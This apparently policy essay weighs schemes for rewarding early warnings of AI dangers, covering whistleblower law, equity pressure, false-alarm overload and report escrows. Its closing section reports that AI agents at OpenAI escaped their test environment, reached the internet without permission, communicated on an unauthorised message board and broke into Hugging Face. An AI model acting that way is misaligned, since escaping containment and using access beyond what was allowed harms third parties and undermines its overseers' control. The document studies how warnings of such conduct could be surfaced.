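It is harder to measure how long insiders wait, because usually only the insider knows when the suspicion began. In the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' 2024 survey of 1,921 workplace frauds, the median fraud had lasted 12 months before detection, and 43% came to light through tips, more than half of them from employees. Some of those employees will have known for most of that time, and others for only a week. Andrew Call and colleagues (2018) studied US enforcement against false financial reporting and found that regulators began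 proceedings sooner when a whistleblower was involved. That gain in speed came after the tip, so it doesn't show that awards made anybody come forward sooner.

The harm to careers is clearer. In Dyck and colleagues' sample, 82% of the employees whose names became public said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2010) interviewed 26 people who had won awards in fraud cases against drug companies. Their payments ranged from $100,000 to $42 million, with a median of $3 million, but most thought the money was small compared with the time they spent and the damage to their careers. Of the 22 who had worked for the companies, 18 had first tried to fix the problem internally. Both studies covered people whose allegations had become public or succeeded, so they may miss those who reported quietly and kept their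 jobs.

Legal protection has often failed to prevent this. *Unfulfilled Expectations* (Moberly 2007) examines more than 700 decisions under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects employees of listed companies who report financial fraud. In the first three years, only 3.6% of whistleblowers won at the initial Labor Department investigation, and 6.5% won on appeal. Some of the others presumably had weak cases, but an employee deciding whether to speak will still notice that whistleblowers rarely won.

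### Does leniency expose cartels sooner?

Before 1993, the US Justice Department received about one leniency application a year. After it made immunity nearly automatic for the first cartel member to confess, it soon received more than one a month. In *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, Nathan Miller (2009) used 20 years of prosecutions to estimate the effect on cartels, including undiscovered ones. Discoveries jumped right after the change, then fell below their earlier level. In Miller's model, this pattern implies that the detection rate rose by about 60% and the rate of cartel formation fell by about 60%. This suggests that leniency exposes cartels sooner, but the estimate relies on assumptions about the cartels that stayed hidden.

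The European evidence is weaker. Steffen Brenner (2009) found that the European Commission's 1996 leniency programme shortened investigations by about a year and a half, but did not find that it made cartels break up earlier. Andreas Stephan (2009) pointed out that many of the cartels it exposed had already collapsed or were under investigation in the US. Companies in that position confess because they expect exposure anyway, so the programme did little to bring the cartels' customers relief sooner.

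In a laboratory experiment, Maria Bigoni and colleagues (*Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust*, 2012) tested the effect of offering money as well as immunity to cartel members who confessed. Immunity alone discouraged cartels from forming, though those that did form tended to be more stable. Adding a reward brought prices down to the competitive level. But everyone in a cartel knew for certain that it existed and broke the rules, and few people who see a first sign of a dangerous AI capability have that certainty.

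### A dangerous model that breaks no law

Suppose a tester finds that an unreleased model gives amateurs useful help with a dangerous pathogen, and managers decide to release it with weak safeguards. If no law forbids this, no authority can impose a penalty, so an award set at 20% of the penalty would be zero. The tester may not be protected either. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, explain that federal law protects government employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger, but generally protects private-sector staff only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing. Most states protect only reports of lawbreaking, though New York is an exception.

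If the company had lied about the model's safety to investors or a federal customer, the tester might still earn an award, either from an SEC fine for misleading investors or from a lawsuit under the False Claims Act. But to prove the lie, the tester would need to know what executives knew and what they told others, which could take months longer than showing that the model is dangerous. These schemes would also reward the tester for staying until the company had made a false statement serious enough to punish.

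California, the EU and the US Senate have each tried to close the gap in protection. California's SB 53 protects an employee who reasonably believes that a developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken SB 53 itself. An employee can therefore speak before anyone is hurt, and well before the company has to report an incident. But the danger must reach the law's catastrophic threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. A model that might help somebody shut down a hospital and kill ten patients would not meet that threshold.

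SB 53 also protects only employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. A software engineer who comes across one alarming log during other work may therefore get no protection, although such a person could easily be the first to see a sign of danger. More helpfully, the law requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel and give employees who use it monthly updates on the response to their reports.

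The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects people who have reasonable grounds to believe their information is true, even if they turn out to be wrong, and it covers breaches that have not happened yet but are very likely to. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks. Failing to do so can be a breach, so the directive covers some dangers that would be lawful elsewhere. It also protects employees who go public if there is imminent danger, or if the authorities have failed to act within a set period, usually three months. But national courts in Europe enforce the directive, so an engineer in San Francisco may get little practical help from it.

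The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill by Republican Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties, covers current and former employees and contractors, whatever their job. They could report a violation of federal law, a security lapse that might let somebody steal advanced AI, or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths, so the hospital case could qualify.

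The words "failure to appropriately respond" could leave early reports unprotected. If a tester discovers a danger on Monday and tells Congress on Tuesday, the company has barely had time to respond, so a court might find no such failure. The same definition applies when the tester tells a manager. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the tester to wait until the company has clearly done too little, unless there is also a security lapse or a breach of federal law. Congress could remove this incentive to wait by protecting reports of the danger itself.

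| | What an employee can report | Who can receive the report | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company with power to act | None |
| EU rules | An actual or likely breach of the AI Act | The company or the authorities, and the public in some cases | None |
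| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | A breach of federal law, a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, or a security lapse | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or people in the company with power to act | None |

An employee who won a case under the Senate bill would get their job back, double their lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. But they would first have to complain to the Labor Department, under the same procedure under which few employees won in Moberly's study. If the department takes more than 180 days, the employee can go to court. The prospect of a large payment after a long case gives employees little reason to speak early, especially if they need a salary in the meantime.

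The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists 22 organisations that support the bill, including the National Whistleblower Center and the National Consumers League. But LegisLetter's *S. 1792* reports that, as of June 2026, the bill had not moved since going to a Senate committee in May 2025. That month Grassley and Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The amendment was still waiting for a vote in late August, and Sayidali and colleagues considered it the proposal's best chance of getting a vote.

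### Shares and silence

Much of an AI researcher's pay can be in company shares, which gives the employer leverage that ordinary whistleblower protection doesn't remove. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, left because he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly. Its exit papers included a promise never to criticise OpenAI. Kokotajlo refused to make it, even though he risked losing shares worth nearly $2 million that he had already earned.

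After Vox reported on the papers, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, meaning shares an employee has worked long enough to own, and never would. He said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published documents that Altman had signed in 2023, which gave the company broad powers over former employees' shares. OpenAI dropped the threat and released most former staff from their promises, and Kokotajlo kept his shares. OpenAI may be right that it never carried out the threat, but the threat gave anyone who believed it just as much reason to stay silent.

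In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They said that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help, because many of the risks they feared did not yet involve breaking any law. In July, the Washington Post reported on a complaint to the SEC alleging that OpenAI's agreements had made staff give up their right to whistleblower awards and seek the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures.

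*Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025) gives agreements of this kind as a reason for the bill, which would prevent any contract from waiving an employee's rights. The bill would have applied to Kokotajlo's exit papers if they had barred a report to Congress, but it would not have protected his freedom to criticise the company in public.

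Unvested shares can give employees a financial reason to wait, even without a threatening contract. Suppose an engineer has $1.5 million of shares that vest evenly over three years, and expects a 40% chance of losing the job after reporting a danger. The expected loss is $600,000 if the engineer reports now, $400,000 in a year, and nothing after three years. If the company grants new shares every year, the engineer will always have unvested shares to lose.

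Evidence from ordinary companies is consistent with this. Andrew Call, Simi Kedia and Shivaram Rajgopal (2016) found that companies gave rank-and-file staff more stock options while misreporting their accounts, and that those that gave more were less likely to face whistleblower allegations. The companies may not have intended to buy silence. Staff who expect to profit from a rising share price may also be slower to believe that something is wrong.

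### The dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute in autumn 2026 concerned whom employees may talk to. Around 1 October, OpenAI fired safety researchers Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni and safety team programme manager Jasmine Wang. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion, and that Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator on the case.

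CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reproduced a statement in which OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

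Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) later reported that OpenAI suspected the three researchers of leaking model designs to an outside expert through the messaging app Signal. It added that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room, so the company had some reason to worry about its secrets. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, identified the expert as Ryan Greenblatt, then of the safety research group Redwood Research. OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Greenblatt.

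The three deny sharing confidential information with outsiders. Their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, gives a separate account of each case:

- Korbak says that the company was still writing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation, and that he tried to follow them as they stood. He says OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR, which was his job.
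- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. The letter says that he coordinated this with board members and senior executives and removed sensitive details before sharing material.
- Wang had permission to use an executive's email for recruiting, and says that the IT department failed to remove the access when she asked. She opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it to the executive within minutes.

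OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Both could be partly true, since somebody can break a confidentiality rule while doing safety work in good faith. The evidence is too thin for the dismissals to prove that voluntary promises of openness don't work, though *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary by a former AI lab employee and two people who support AI whistleblowers, treats them as proof. But employees have to decide what is safe before the facts come out, and the three dismissed researchers say that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

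In the earlier example of two engineers who each hope the other will report, there was a 51% chance that neither spoke in the first week. If seeing colleagues lose their jobs raises the loss they expect from speaking from 2 to 5, that chance rises to about 83%. It could rise even if OpenAI was right to fire all three, as long as the remaining staff can't tell what the three did wrong. Korbak and colleagues ask the company to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which would help whichever account of the firings is correct.

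SB 53 and the Senate bill would probably not have protected most of the disputed conversations. Both cover reports to the authorities and to people inside the company, but not conversations with METR or an independent researcher. An employee with a puzzling result may need that kind of expert to find out whether the result is worth reporting. A law could allow such conversations with approved evaluators who have agreed to keep trade secrets, without letting staff send model designs to anyone they like.

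Both measures do cover telling superiors, but that can be useless if the superiors don't act. Twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman on 29 October asking for a promise not to fire people for sharing safety information. According to Constantin, their letter cites a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face intrusion, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives reportedly replied that tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time.

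### Should AI insiders receive awards?

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which US senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in 2025, would pay people who report illegal exports of advanced AI chips 10 to 30% of the resulting fine. Chip smuggling suits such awards because it is illegal, leaves a trail of shipments and can lead to a large fine.

Paying whistleblowers a share of the penalty works less well for dangerous models. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so a 20% share of one penalty would be at most $200,000, about a tenth of what Kokotajlo stood to lose. A 20% share of a $300 million fine under the EU's AI Act would be $60 million, but EU law offers no award. Under either law, an employee who reported a lawful danger would get nothing, because there would be no penalty to share.

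A government could instead pay a fixed amount for any warning that an expert panel judged important, whether or not anyone had broken the law. A fixed award wouldn't grow with the harm, so the employee would gain nothing by letting the danger get worse. But the award would have to be large. The engineer whose expected loss is $600,000 in shares, and who thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the panel will judge the warning important, would need an award of $3 million to break even.

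In 2014, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority argued against whistleblower awards in general. They had examined the US schemes for Parliament and found no evidence that payments increased the number or quality of reports. They also worried that money would tempt staff to entrap colleagues and bypass internal channels. The later study of the False Claims Act considerably weakens the first objection. Britain's tax authority changed course in November 2025 and began offering whistleblowers 15 to 30% of the tax it recovers in large cases.

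The worry that employees will bypass internal channels is more serious in AI, where a manager can often stop a training run faster than any regulator could. The SEC's rule for ordinary employees partly addresses this, because those who tell the company first keep their place in line if they report to the SEC within 120 days. An employee trying to build a strong claim may also copy secret model weights or training methods that a foreign government would want, so a scheme should pay only for reports to a secure official channel and should not expect the employee to bring the files.

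Award schemes also attract far more tips than they pay for. In the 2023 financial year the SEC received 18,354 tips and paid 68 people. SEC staff have sorted such tips for more than a decade, but few government offices could yet judge thousands of claims about model behaviour.

Protecting an employee's shares might bring in early warnings at much lower cost. A law could require a company to keep a dismissed employee's shares vesting until a court or the Labor Department has ruled on whether the dismissal was retaliation. The engineer in the example would then risk much less by reporting today instead of waiting three years, and nobody would have to prove that the danger was real. To stop people from making reports just to keep their shares, the rule could apply only to reports made before the company began disciplinary action.

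## How can a scheme reward speed without rewarding false alarms?

Investigators have to check every early report, including the false alarms. When they receive more reports than they can check, making it easier to report can reduce the number of dangers they find.

### When more reports find fewer dangers

Suppose people at AI companies make 1,000 ambiguous observations a year, of which 10 are signs of real dangers and 990 are harmless. If the bar for reporting is low, people report nine of the real dangers and 99 of the harmless observations. If the bar is high, they report five real dangers and about ten harmless observations.

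An office that can investigate 50 reports a year can check everything that clears the high bar, so it finds five dangers. With the low bar it receives 108 reports, and if it chooses 50 of them at random, it finds on average

$$9 \times \tfrac{50}{108} \approx 4.2.$$

If it instead reads reports in the order they arrive, it ends the year with 58 unread, and a warning that arrives the next day goes unread for about 14 months.

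More staff would reverse the result, because the office would find more dangers with the low bar once it could investigate more than 60 reports a year. Better sorting would also help. Suppose people mark the 15 reports that would have cleared the high bar. The office investigates those first and finds five dangers, then uses its other 35 investigations on the 93 weaker reports, which have four more dangers among them.

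| Dangers found | High bar | Low bar, random choice | Low bar, strongest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 investigations a year | 5 | 4.2 | 6.5 |
| 80 investigations a year | 5 | 6.7 | 7.8 |
| 108 investigations a year | 5 | 9 | 9 |

If people mark their reports honestly, the low bar never does worse than the high one, because the office can leave the weak reports unread. But people who want attention or money have a reason to mark every report as strong.

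### Banks that report too much

US banks have to report transactions that look like money laundering. The government can fine a bank for missing one, but not for reporting an innocent customer. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) shows how this can lead banks to report so much that their reports become useless.

Suppose a bank thinks there is a one-in-1,000 chance that a transfer is criminal. If the transfer is criminal and the bank doesn't report it, the authorities have a 10% chance of finding out. Filing a report costs $50. If the fine for not reporting is $100,000, staying silent costs the bank $10 on average, so it doesn't file. Raising the fine to $1 million raises that average to $100, so the bank files a report on a customer who is almost certainly innocent.

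In Takáts' model, raising the fine from zero initially increases successful prosecutions, because banks start to monitor their customers. If the fine is too high, banks report everything, and prosecutions fall back to where they would be with no reports. This happens because a bank can only report or not report, and can't convey how suspicious it is.

The American figures fit this pattern. Fines and restitution for money laundering rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. The number of reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year in the late 1990s and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004, but prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. Prosecutors may have had other reasons to bring fewer cases, and Takáts calls the evidence scattered.

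Pressure on banks to report suspicious transactions can produce useful reports as well as false alarms. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared Italian banks that the authorities inspected in 2012 and 2013 with banks they did not. Inspections led banks to file more reports, mainly when the authorities took some action afterwards, and the additional reports included both high-quality and poor ones. A bank that has been reporting too little can improve under pressure, but one that already reports every plausible case can add only implausible ones.

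Institutions filed 4.8 million of these reports in fiscal year 2025, up from 4.3 million three years earlier, according to the *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) from FinCEN, the US agency that collects them. In 88.6% of the cases that the tax authority's criminal investigators opened, the main subject appeared in at least one filing under the bank secrecy law, but only 11.7% of their investigations began with such a filing. The reports are therefore useful much more often as evidence about someone already under suspicion than as a first sign of wrongdoing. An archive of minor AI incidents might be valuable in the same way, even if it gave few early warnings.

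US Treasury officials have acknowledged that the perceived duty to file every borderline case "flooded the system with noise", as PYMNTS reported. FinCEN proposed new rules for banks' anti-money-laundering programmes in April 2026. JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* (2026) notes that officials criticised the existing system for measuring success by the volume of policies and reports.

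Takáts recommended lowering fines, temporarily exempting banks that report well from them, and charging a fee for each report. In the example above, a $60 fee would raise the cost of filing to $110, and the bank would stop reporting the innocent customer. The government could return the fees to the industry as a whole and still keep the incentive. Takáts also warned that technology would make the problem worse by making reports cheaper to file. Thomson Reuters now expects AI agents to cause a surge in reports.

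Only part of this applies to AI companies. Takáts' case for lower fines depends on banks being honest informants about other people's crimes. An AI company reporting on its own model has something to hide, so it may need the threat of a substantial fine to report at all. But a regulator who punishes only silence should still expect AI companies to report trivial incidents along with serious ones.

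### AI-written reports at curl

The maintainers of curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet, closed their bug bounty at the end of January 2026 after a flood of worthless AI-written reports, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) by curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg. The bounty had run since April 2019 and paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws. In its early years, Stenberg writes, more than 15% of reports described real flaws. From 2025 fewer than 5% did, so maintainers had to read over 20 reports to find one flaw, up from fewer than seven.

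The curl bounty paid only for confirmed flaws, which discourages bad reports when they are expensive to write. If a report takes $500 worth of work and a confirmed flaw earns $5,000, sending it is profitable on average only if it has more than a 10% chance of being right. If AI cuts the cost to $5, that threshold falls to one in 1,000. In its closing notice, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the curl project blamed "too strong incentives" to make up problems.

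Reports fell sharply in February, but the end of the bounty may not have been the only cause, because the project had also moved its reporting form to another website. When the form returned to the original site in March, reports came in about twice as fast as in 2025, but now 15 to 16% of them described real flaws. Maintainers of more than 20 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they had seen the same change. Better AI tools therefore probably explain more of the improvement than the end of the bounty does. Bounties can't fully explain the earlier flood of reports either, because other projects that paid them, such as Ruby and Node, had seen no comparable rise.

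By November the project had confirmed 81 flaws in 2026, nearly as many as the bounty had found in almost seven years. Some came from AI scans that the maintainers had asked for. One of these scans, run by Anthropic, reported 45 security flaws in a single email. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, says that the maintainers confirmed five and judged 36 to be ordinary bugs. Three of the other four were not bugs, and the fix proposed for the last would have created the flaw that the report described. The scanner usually found real bugs but greatly overstated how serious they were.

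True reports can overwhelm people too. In May Stenberg wrote that reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate and that his wife had become worried about his working hours. In July the curl project accepted security reports only from customers with support contracts. Stenberg wrote that the maintainers would wait until August to read about any emergency. In September a researcher at Anthropic reported one of the worst curl flaws in years, and the team confirmed it within hours. If the researcher had found it in early July, the maintainers would not have read the report for weeks.

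Since 26 October the project has asked people to report minor flaws in public, where anyone can help to assess and fix them. More than 90% of recent reports are about minor flaws. Public reporting gives attackers slightly longer to exploit these flaws, but Stenberg accepts this to keep the private channel clear for serious ones. An AI company could do something similar with mild failures of its models, but it would need to be confident that it could recognise a serious one.

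### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

Besides causing overload, false alarms may lead people to ignore later warnings, as in the fable of the boy who cried wolf. Researchers have studied this effect most closely with warnings of bad weather, and their results conflict.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, by Simmons and Sutter, found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where false tornado warnings were more common, other things being equal. But *Cry Wolf Effect*, by Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), found that a county's actual false alarm rate did not predict whether residents of the south-eastern states took shelter. Residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. Surprisingly, those who believed false alarms were common were more likely to protect themselves. Casualties seem the better measure, since people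 may misremember or misreport what they did, but counties also differ in ways that a statistical comparison can fail to account for.

How a warning is worded may matter as much as how often warnings are wrong. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports that Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn found people were more likely to trust and follow a weather warning that gave a probability. This makes sense because someone told there is a 20% chance of ice has no reason to feel deceived when the road stays dry. A tester who warns of a danger could also state its probability, which would help investigators decide what to check first.

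### Paying in two stages

A payer could make a small payment for an early report and a larger one if investigators confirm the danger. Suppose a tester sees an odd result and thinks there is a 10% chance that it reveals a real danger. Writing it up takes $500 worth of time. The scheme pays $200 for the report and another $5,000 on confirmation, so the tester can expect

$$200 + 0.1 \times 5{,}000 - 500 = 200$$

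dollars from reporting. Without the small payment, the tester would only break even. If $a$ is the first payment, $B$ the second and $c$ the cost of reporting, a report is worth making when the chance of being right is above $(c-a)/B$, which is 6% here.

But the tester could also wait until it is clear whether the danger is real and write a report only if it is, which saves $500 of work nine times out of ten. If a late report still earns $5,000 but not the $200, waiting is worth $0.1 \times (5{,}000 - 500) = 450$ dollars, more than twice as much as reporting now. The scheme therefore has to pay less for a late report, which is a form of discounting. The last column of the table shows what happens when it pays $2,000 for one.

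| Tester's chance of being right | Report now | Wait, if a late report earns $5,000 | Wait, if a late report earns $2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −$200 | $90 | $30 |
| 10% | $200 | $450 | $150 |
| 50% | $2,200 | $2,250 | $750 |

If late reports earn $5,000, even the tester who is 50% sure does slightly better by waiting. If they earn $2,000, anyone more than about 9% sure reports at once, and people with weaker evidence keep looking. These figures assume that waiting settles the question and that nobody else reports first. The first-report rule would give a tester who expected competition another reason to hurry.

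To set the amounts, the payer needs to know what an investigation costs and how much harm an early warning would prevent. Suppose an investigation costs $20,000 and catching a danger early saves $250,000. A report is then worth having if its chance of being right is above about 8%, counting the tester's time, so the payments in the example are roughly correct. If catching the danger early saves $10 million instead, the payer should want reports with as little as a 0.2% chance of being right, and would have to offer more at the first stage.

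The payer also has to know what reporting costs people, which varies widely. The engineer in the section on whistleblowers expected to lose $600,000 in shares, so an offer of $200 and $5,000 would be irrelevant. Someone using AI to write reports at $5 each would have a reason to send thousands if any submission earned $200. The payer could avoid this by making the first payment only for reports that pass a quick check, such as whether they include a working demonstration. Stenberg asks people who report flaws in curl for a script that triggers the flaw, partly because it helps prove that the flaw is real. In the low-bar example, paying for all 108 reports and all nine real dangers would cost $66,600 a year, not counting the investigations.

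### Warnings that remove their own evidence

Suppose the tester's odd result suggests that a model can reach the internet from its test environment, engineers close the connection the same day, and nothing bad happens afterwards. That outcome doesn't show whether the warning was right, because it would have been the same if the tester had been mistaken.

A quick repair can destroy the proof that a warning was right, which weakens any scheme that pays when warnings are confirmed. If this happens in half of the cases where the danger is real, the tester's chance of the larger payment falls from 10% to 5%, and reporting loses $50 on average. The tester may then prefer to wait until the model has done some damage, because damage is easy to prove. A company that wants to avoid embarrassment has a motive to repair the fault quickly and quietly, then record the warning as a false alarm.

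The best way is to confirm the hazard without waiting for the harm. The curl team does this by running the script on a copy of the program, since a flaw is real whether or not an attacker has used it. An AI company could save the model and test environment before the repair and let someone outside the team repeat the test in isolation. This would work well for an open connection or a dangerous capability.

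It would work less well for a sign of misalignment that appeared once and never came back, or for a danger that depends on how millions of people would have used a product. In those cases, a panel could judge whether the evidence justified action on the day the tester reported it. The tester would then earn the larger payment for a sensible warning even if the danger turned out not to exist. But the panel would have to rely on its own judgement, so a persuasive report might do better than a careful one.

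### Deposits and track records

A deposit discourages careless reports by making them expensive again. Suppose the reporter puts down an amount $D$, gets it back if the report is right, and loses it otherwise. With no first payment, a report is worth making only when the chance of being right is above

$$\frac{c + D}{B + D}.$$

If AI has cut the cost of a report to $5 and a confirmed danger earns $5,000, reporting is profitable whenever the chance of confirmation is above 0.1%. A deposit of about $315, forfeited if the danger isn't confirmed, raises this threshold to 6%. Accurate reporters get the deposit back, unlike the fee that Takáts proposed for banks.

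But someone whose warnings are right one time in ten will lose the deposit on the other nine, and may not have the money to keep trying. Stenberg rejected charging people to report flaws in curl. He thought payments across borders and disputes over refunds would create more work, and that a charge would keep out some people with real findings. A payment may also leave a trail that could identify an employee who wants to stay anonymous. A scheme could take the deposit only for careless or dishonest reports, but somebody would have to decide which reports those were.

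Another way to sort reports is to give more weight to people with a good record. People could give a probability with each report and be scored under a proper scoring rule, because simply counting how often they were right would punish anyone who honestly reports a 10% risk. Someone who files 20 reports at 10%, of which two prove correct, has judged the risk well. Investigators could then take the reports with the highest probabilities first, and anyone who exaggerated to get attention would lose standing.

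Track records were not enough to protect curl from false alarms. HackerOne, the site that handled its reports, has a reputation system, but most people who report flaws to curl have never sent it anything before. An engineer who comes across one alarming log in a whole career will have no track record either. An office that can run 50 investigations a year might therefore reserve ten for newcomers, chosen partly at random. It would find fewer dangers in the short run if newcomers were less reliable, but it would learn which of them to trust.

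### Sealed reports and information escrows

A person who needs time to gather evidence may fear that someone else will report first. One remedy is a sealed, time-stamped report. The person writes down what they know and publishes only a cryptographic fingerprint of the document, a short code computed from the text that doesn't reveal it. When they later release the document, anyone can check that it matches the code and therefore existed when the code was published.

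A sealed report protects the author's claim to have been first, but it doesn't warn anyone until it is opened. It can also reward waiting, since the author no longer has to worry about rivals. People could also seal many reports and open only the successful ones. Someone who sealed 100 independent warnings, each with a 1% chance of coming true, would have a 63% chance of at least one success. A scheme could deal with both problems by registering every sealed report and opening it after, say, 30 days. Cartel members who reserve a place in the queue for leniency often face a similar time limit.

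Another fear is being the only person to complain. In *Information Escrows*, Ayres and Unkovic (2012) proposed a remedy mainly for victims of sexual harassment, though they also discussed whistleblowers. A person leaves an allegation with a trusted intermediary, who keeps it secret until someone else makes a matching allegation, then sends both to the authorities. Neither person knows whether they are the first. The second person can't have copied the first unless they conspired, so similar details make both accounts more believable.

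An escrow could get both engineers to report a danger when each had hoped the other would do it. If the escrow opens the reports only after both engineers have submitted them, neither can leave the job to the other. As long as an unopened report carries no risk, both do best to submit immediately.

Requiring two reports would also remove many false alarms. Suppose two people independently judge each of the 1,000 observations, and each reports 90% of the real dangers and 10% of the harmless oddities. An escrow that opens only when both people report the same observation would release about eight real dangers and ten false alarms, compared with five and ten under the high bar. But if both people rely on the same faulty test, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the second report will add little.

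The main weakness is that the escrow may never release some reports. If a second person sees only half of the 1,000 observations, the escrow would release reports of about four real dangers and hold single reports of about five others. Some of the people who filed those single reports might have gone straight to the authorities without the escrow. Ayres and Unkovic would let people do that at any time, even after submitting a report. They concluded that escrows are most useful where people report too little and more than one person is likely to know of the wrongdoing.

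Both conditions often hold in a large AI company, but matching reports could be difficult. A simple matching rule would treat complementary facts, such as a model's ability to escape and a gap in its test environment, as separate subjects. Someone with technical knowledge would have to read the reports, but the intermediaries Ayres and Unkovic describe usually have little discretion. For a danger that could cause harm within days, the escrow might also have to open after a single report, which would expose a person who had been promised protection.

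### Prizes awarded years later

A prize committee could wait until the facts are known and then reward whoever gave the first useful warning. Unlike a forecasting platform, it would not need anyone to write the right question in advance, so it could reward a warning about a danger nobody else had imagined. For example, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that chemicals in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer, and in 1995 they shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for their work on ozone. They can hardly have been counting on a prize when they gave the warning, so their case doesn't show that a prize would make people speak sooner.

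An announced prize might have more effect. At an interest rate of 5%, $100,000 in ten years is worth about $61,000 today. Someone with a 10% chance of being right should value it at about $6,100, or about $1,200 if there is a one-in-five chance that the committee will judge them to have been first. That is still more than the $500 it costs the tester to write a report. But few people plan for a prize ten years away, and someone who has just lost a job can't use it to pay rent. A potential winner could sell a share of the prize to investors, who would want to hear the evidence before they paid.

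A prize awarded in hindsight can also reward luck, because among thousands of people who predict different disasters, a few will be right by chance. The committee would need to count a candidate's failed warnings as well as the successful one, and to pay only for warnings that reached someone who could act on them. It would also find it easier to reward a warning that people ignored than one that worked, because the disaster proves the ignored warning right. To recognise a danger that somebody averted, the committee would need the original evidence, so the company would have to keep the model and its records for as long as the prize remained open.

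## What would each scheme have revealed before the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026?

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their test environment during a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face, which runs a popular website for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI staff had seen warning signs since late May, but the public learned about them only in August. Probably none of the schemes would have revealed these signs in time, mainly because none clearly paid for such signs or required anyone to report them.

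### Who knew what, and when

Most of the known dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report the company published with it on 26 August.

| Date | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | That team |
| 27 June | Staff trace a security alert to a hacking test and advise that the test need not stop | On-call security staff |
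| 4–5 July | An internal service fails, and staff find that it has been under unauthorised control | The leaders handling the outage |
| 6–7 July | OpenAI privately reports a software flaw to JFrog, the maker of the service, and resumes the tests | OpenAI and, for the flaw, JFrog |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, but not who was responsible |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion | The public, but not who was responsible |
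| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to the link with its own models | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | The public |

OpenAI says the leaders who dealt with the July outage did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered that agents were communicating. But according to its technical report, the staff who answered the alert on 27 June had already traced it to agents using such a board. These complementary facts don't seem to have reached the same person in time. Nothing published suggests that anyone withheld them in the hope of a reward.

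OpenAI's two documents differ slightly on how far the company was at fault. The summary says some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", while the technical report says only that they "could have".

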